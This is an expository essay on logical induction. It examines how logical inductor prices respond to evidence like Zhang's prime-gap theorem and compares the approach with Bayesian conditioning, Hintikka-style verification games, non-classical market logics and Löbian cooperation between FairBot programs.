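Glymour drew a more radical conclusion from the Mercury case than most who tried to answer him. In a passage that Sprenger quotes, Glymour argues that a structural connection with the theory makes evidence relevant, and that changes in degree of belief are at best a by-product. Sprenger thinks this argument rejects the whole Bayesian account of confirmation rather than exposing a fault in how it treats old evidence.

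Heuristic arguments come close to what Glymour wanted. The estimate for Goldbach's conjecture explains that 96 has more splits than 98 because 96 is divisible by 3, and this explanation is equally good whether a reader sees the table before or after it. A heuristic estimator does not record when anyone discovered a fact, and the order of its arguments is not supposed to affect its estimate.

But the person supplying the arguments may already know the answer. Someone who had counted the splits of a million could leave out corrections that moved the estimate away from that count and stop once it was close. Here, applying the correction for every prime prevents this. For a conjecture with no such standard list of corrections, a reader who sees only the finished argument can't tell how many other arguments its author tried first.

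## What can be said of one sentence on one day

Garrabrant and colleagues opened their 2016 paper by asking how much Zhang's theorem on prime gaps should raise confidence in the twin prime conjecture. Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other. The conjecture, that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2, implies this theorem, so a Bayesian who conditions on the theorem divides her prior probability for the conjecture by her prior probability for the theorem. If she had given the conjecture 90% and the theorem 95%, she should raise the conjecture to about 94.7%. If she had given the theorem 99%, she should raise the conjecture only to 90.9%.

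Logical induction has no such rule, so any answer has to come from the theorems about prices. Coherence in the limit gives a weak constraint. Zhang's theorem implies that at least one even gap below 70 million occurs infinitely often. There are about 35 million such gaps, each with its own sentence, such as "infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2". In a theory strong enough for Zhang's proof, the final prices of these sentences must add up to at least $1. If they were all equal, each would be at least about 3 millionths of a cent. Mathematicians have since lowered the bound to 246, which leaves 123 gaps and an average of at least 0.8 cents. That is far below mathematicians' confidence in the twin prime conjecture, and the price for a gap of 2 could be lower than the average. The constraint also applies only to final prices, not to prices on the day the theorem appears.

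### Ruining one day's prices

Someone can take a logical inductor, change every price on any finite number of days, and still have a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues call this closure under finite perturbations. In their example, every price on day 23 becomes 0.

Setting every price on day 23 to 0 is allowed because no efficient trader can exploit the changed market. Suppose one could. Then we could write a second efficient trader that copies the first but makes no trades on day 23. Wherever the first trader's rule refers to a price on day 23, the second uses 0, so the two place the same orders on every other day. Their worth differs only by the first trader's gain or loss from its day 23 trades, which is fixed in each world and can't exceed the number of shares it traded that day. The second trader would therefore exploit the original market, which no efficient trader can do.

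For any sentence, any day and any fraction between 0 and 1, some logical inductor gives the sentence that price on that day. When Zhang's theorem enters the deductive process, the criterion allows one logical inductor to raise the price of the twin prime conjecture from 90 cents to 95 and another to cut it to 1 cent. The opinions a human mathematician holds during her lifetime can't violate the criterion either, because some logical inductor starts with exactly those opinions.

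Garrabrant and colleagues criticized earlier modifications of probability theory for allowing a sentence any probability until a proof is found, even 100% for each of two incompatible outputs of a program. Their criterion also allows this for any one program on any one day. It rules out only infinitely many such mistakes over a sequence of programs that an efficient program can list.

An advantage of this tolerance is that a market can give a sentence probability 0 one day and raise it the next, whereas a Bayesian can never raise a probability of 0 by conditioning.

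### One sentence in many sequences

The twin prime conjecture comes first in the list of sentences about gaps, but it might come 5,000th in a list of conjectures for which someone has proved a weaker version. Suppose 80% of the conjectures on the second list are theorems, the rest are refutable, and no efficient rule can separate the two. The price of the nth conjecture on day n must then approach 80 cents. This is the closest logical induction comes to answering the question about Zhang, because here the proof of a weaker version counts as evidence.

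The theorem doesn't require the 5,000th price to be near 80 cents, because replacing the first 5,000 conjectures with others wouldn't change the limit. The twin prime conjecture may also belong to a list of problems that have stayed open for a century, a different proportion of which are theorems. We could use a list that repeats the conjecture forever so that it always counts, but the theorems would then imply only that its price converges, and that the limit is $1 if the conjecture is provable and $0 if it is refutable.

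Waiting doesn't solve the problem, because no program can compute, for every theorem, a day by which its price will be close to $1. When Garrabrant and colleagues write that a market learns a pattern "in a timely manner", they mean only that the error on the nth sentence on day n eventually stays below any given margin, with no limit on how long this takes.

The same gap between a single sentence and a sequence appears even when the market itself determines whether the sentence is true. For example, the sentence "the price of φ on day n is above 70 cents" has its own price on day n. Garrabrant and colleagues write that for a particular φ and n it is "hard to say" whether this price will be right, because the market may not yet have learned how the sentence is connected to the price of φ. For an efficiently computable sequence of such sentences, they prove that the prices approach $1 for the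 true ones and $0 for the false ones, except where the price of φ is very close to 70 cents.

### Other standards that apply only in the limit

Statisticians call an estimator consistent if it approaches the right value as the data accumulate. An estimator that returns 17 for the first million observations and the average of the data after that is consistent. Statisticians still find consistency useful because it rules out methods that never approach the right value. Solomonoff's predictor has a similar freedom in its early predictions, which depend on the universal computer we choose.

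The logical induction criterion can be defended in the same way. It excludes a reasoner who gives every sentence probability 0 until someone proves it, even though she too ends up certain of every theorem. It also brings together many of the properties that people had wanted from a reasoner without logical omniscience. Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 such properties. They designed their algorithm to satisfy two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation in practice, and proved that ten others follow.

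The comparison with statistics has a weakness, because statisticians usually know how fast their errors shrink. A statistician with 20 observations can also rely on principles other than consistency. The defence is a good reason to judge methods by the criterion, but it doesn't provide a probability for the twin prime conjecture.

### What the algorithm adds

Once we fix the order in which the logical induction algorithm lists traders and fractions, it determines the price of the twin prime conjecture on the days before and after Zhang's theorem appears. We can't then change a day's prices at will, because the market maker has to keep the trading firm's gain on day n to at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars.

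The algorithm also limits how often the market can make some mistakes. Suppose a trader buys one share in a theorem for 90 cents or less, waits for the proof, and then looks for another. It gains at least 10 cents each time, and an allowance of $1 is enough for it. If it is first on the firm's list, it can't gain more than $12, so it can make only about 120 of these purchases. If it is tenth, it can make about 61,000, and if it is hundredth, about 8 × 10³¹. These limits don't give a date by which the mistakes must stop, since each proof may take a very long time. While the trader waits, the market can misprice any number of other theorems.

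The order of the traders also affects how the algorithm responds to Zhang's theorem. Suppose a trader buys shares in a conjecture whenever someone proves a weaker version. Until the trader has won some bets, the most that all its copies together can risk after weighting is $1 if it is first on the list and about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰ dollars if it is hundredth. If it is first, Zhang's theorem might raise the price noticeably. If it is hundredth, it would have almost no effect until it had profited from many other conjectures. Mathematics doesn't determine the order, so the algorithm's answer, like the Bayesian's, depends on weights that someone chose beforehand.

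### Which traders to admit

The criterion requires that no polynomial-time trader can exploit the market, but Garrabrant and colleagues chose this class of traders mainly for convenience. They expect a stricter time limit on traders to produce "dumber" inductors that run faster.

Suppose it takes about n² steps to settle the nth sentence in a sequence. Polynomial-time traders can settle it on day n, so its price that day must approach the correct value as n grows. If we admit only linear-time traders and they can't distinguish the sentences from coin tosses, the price may stay near 50 cents. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues suggested trying such simple traders in a limited area of mathematics, using standard approximation methods to find the prices. They left open the empirical question of whether the result would learn logical patterns well.

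Widening the class of traders that a market must withstand can push its prices closer to the truth. If no polynomial-time rule can predict the digit of π in position 2ⁿ, a market that only has to withstand polynomial-time traders should price "it is a 7" at about 10 cents on day n. A trader allowed 3ⁿ steps can calculate the digit once n is large, so a market that has to withstand such traders must price the sentence near $0 or $1.

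But no computable market can withstand every computable trader. The sentence χₙ is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. With enough time, a trader could run the market's program in advance, find that price, and place a fixed order to buy one share if the price is below 50 cents or sell one if it isn't. A fixed order doesn't change with prices, so it meets the continuity requirement. The trader gains at least 50 cents each time and can wait for one bet to be settled before making the next. The class of traders must therefore exclude those fast enough to calculate the market's prices in advance.

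Changing the time limit doesn't help with one sentence, because a program can have the answer to any single question built in. So only an infinite sequence of questions can be hard for efficient programs.

### Sentences whose shares never pay out

If the twin prime conjecture is independent of PA, no proof or refutation will ever settle its shares. The theorems still require its final price to be above $0 and below $1, and the final prices of the conjecture and its negation to add up to $1.

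Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger result, which applies to whole theories. If a program can produce a list of sentences, and the sentences are jointly consistent with the theory a logical inductor starts from, then the inductor's final prices for them all stay above some fixed positive amount. The usual axioms of set theory form an infinite list, and we can let the nth sentence state that the first n axioms are all true. A logical inductor that starts with only pure logic therefore leaves some probability for all the axioms together, provided they are consistent. A reasoner that gave each axiom a probability of 50% and treated them as independent would give all of them together a probability of 0.

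Simple patterns among independent sentences also get higher prices. Suppose the language includes true-or-false symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, and the theory has no axioms about them, so any combination of truth values is consistent. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for some positive constant C, the final price of any finite combination is at least C times the probability Solomonoff's predictor gives to the corresponding string of bits. If a 40-bit program prints a million zeros, the price of "the first million are all false" is at least C × 2⁻⁴⁰, whereas treating the symbols as fair coin tosses would give 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰.

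These results leave a wide range of possible prices, because C depends on the market. Where the algorithm's price falls within that range depends largely on bets that no proof will settle. A trader that buys shares in an independent sentence can always lose its stake in some plausible world, so that part of its budget stays tied up unless it sells the shares, and it never gains influence by being right about the sentence. The final price therefore depends on the traders' original weights, what they have won on other sentences, and what they could gain by selling to one another.

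### Settling bets with a game

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh looked for a way to make such shares pay out. A simple idea is to replace "every number" and "some number" with "every number up to t" and "some number up to t" on day t. They show that this fails for the sentence "some number is at least as large as every number". The sentence is false, but the version for numbers up to t is true every day, because t itself is such a number. They also prove that no program can assign daily values that approach 1 for every true sentence and 0 for every false one, even just for sentences with up to four alternations of "every" and "some". Such a program would yield a simpler formula that defines truth for these sentences, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

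One way to price a mathematical sentence is to adapt a game devised by the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. A Verifier tries to show that the sentence is true, and a Falsifier tries to show that it is false. They go through the sentence from left to right. At each "some", the Verifier names a finite list of numbers, and at each "every", the Falsifier does. A finite calculation then decides who wins $1. The price of the sentence is what traders will pay to play as Verifier. For "some number is at least as large as every number", the Verifier names numbers first, and the Falsifier wins by naming a number larger than all of them.

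For the twin prime conjecture, the Falsifier names some numbers and the Verifier must find a pair of twin primes above each. If the largest number is a million, she can answer with 1,000,037 and 1,000,039. Near 10¹⁰⁰, pairs should be about 40,000 apart on average, according to the heuristic estimate, so a computer could find one quickly. Traders might therefore pay nearly $1 to play as Verifier, although nobody has proved the conjecture. Zhang's theorem would give them little reason to pay more, because it doesn't help anyone find primes that differ by 2.

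The game and a logical inductor over PA also assign different values to "PA never proves a contradiction". In the game, the Falsifier names some possible proofs, and the Verifier wins if none of them proves a contradiction. If PA is consistent, the Verifier always wins, so playing as Verifier is worth $1. But the logical inductor must give the sentence a final price below $1.

This answers part of their objection to logical induction, because no formal theory has to decide who wins. They also object that logical induction doesn't extend easily beyond formal logic, whereas the game can end with an observation instead of a calculation. But the game's prices depend on what the players can find. If every x has a suitable y but no program can find it in the allowed time, the Verifier may lose even though the sentence is true. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh connect this with constructivism, the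 view that proving something exists requires a way to construct it.

### Markets without classical logic

Logical induction assumes classical logic. In every plausible world, exactly one of S and "not S" is true, so their final prices must add up to $1. The market's success is therefore no evidence that a reasoner ought to use classical logic or standard probability.

The assumption is clearer in a version of the market with explicit exchange rules. Anyone with a fifth of a share in S and a fifth in "not S" may exchange them for 20 cents. If S costs 50 cents and "not S" costs 45, a trader can buy both fifths for 19 cents and make a cent. Without this rule, nothing requires the two prices to add up to $1. They needn't do so in a market based on intuitionistic logic, which doesn't accept "S or not S" for every sentence. Conditioning on "S or not S" restores the usual relation.

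An informal sketch describes the logic that would arise from trading alone. The market sells goods priced between $0 and $1, and one good implies another if exchanging the first for the second can never lose money. For example, a ticket that pays if tomorrow is both cloudy and rainy implies a ticket that pays if it rains. A dollar acts as a true sentence because no good is ever worth more. To bet against a good G, a trader sells a share and sets aside $1 in case the price rises to that level. The trader's position is worth $1 minus the price of G, which matches the definition of "not G" in Jan Łukasiewicz's many-valued logic. Nobody has turned the sketch into a complete algorithm.

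### Opinions needed for a decision

People making a decision usually need an opinion about a particular sentence by a particular day. Nobody can direct the market to work on one question, so Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a separate program might study a sentence such as Goldbach's conjecture and consult a partly trained logical inductor about which other facts are relevant.

Making decisions can also involve reasoning from suppositions that turn out to be impossible. In 1993 a mathematician could have said that if Fermat's last theorem were false, some elliptic curves would lack a property called modularity. Now that the theorem has been proved, in standard logic any statement follows from its falsity. A deterministic program that compares three actions has the same problem, because its own code rules out the two it won't take. In a logical inductor, the price conditional on a refuted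 sentence is a ratio of two prices that both approach 0, and no theorem guarantees that the ratio is reasonable.

Joseph Halpern and Caspar Oesterheld have given examples of games and decision problems that depend on logical questions. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh note that a fixed calculation settles the question in each example, because the game has to give its reward at some point.

The two programs in Levine's example can read each other's code and play such a game. Each chooses whether to cooperate. Both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does, but each gains by refusing, whatever the other does. A program called FairBot cooperates exactly when it can prove in PA that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, which states that if PA proves "if S is provable, then S is true", then PA proves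 S. Let S be "both FairBots cooperate". PA can verify that if S has a proof, both programs will find it and cooperate. So PA proves S, and both programs cooperate.

A real program has to stop searching eventually. Andrew Critch's version considers only proofs of up to k symbols, and two copies cooperate if k is large enough. Levine poses an open problem here about proof length rather than logical induction. Given a proof of n symbols that S is true if it is provable, how many symbols might the shortest proof of S need? A polynomial bound with explicit constants would help to show how long two such programs must search before they cooperate. As a first step, he suggests running the search for particular pairs of programs and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate.
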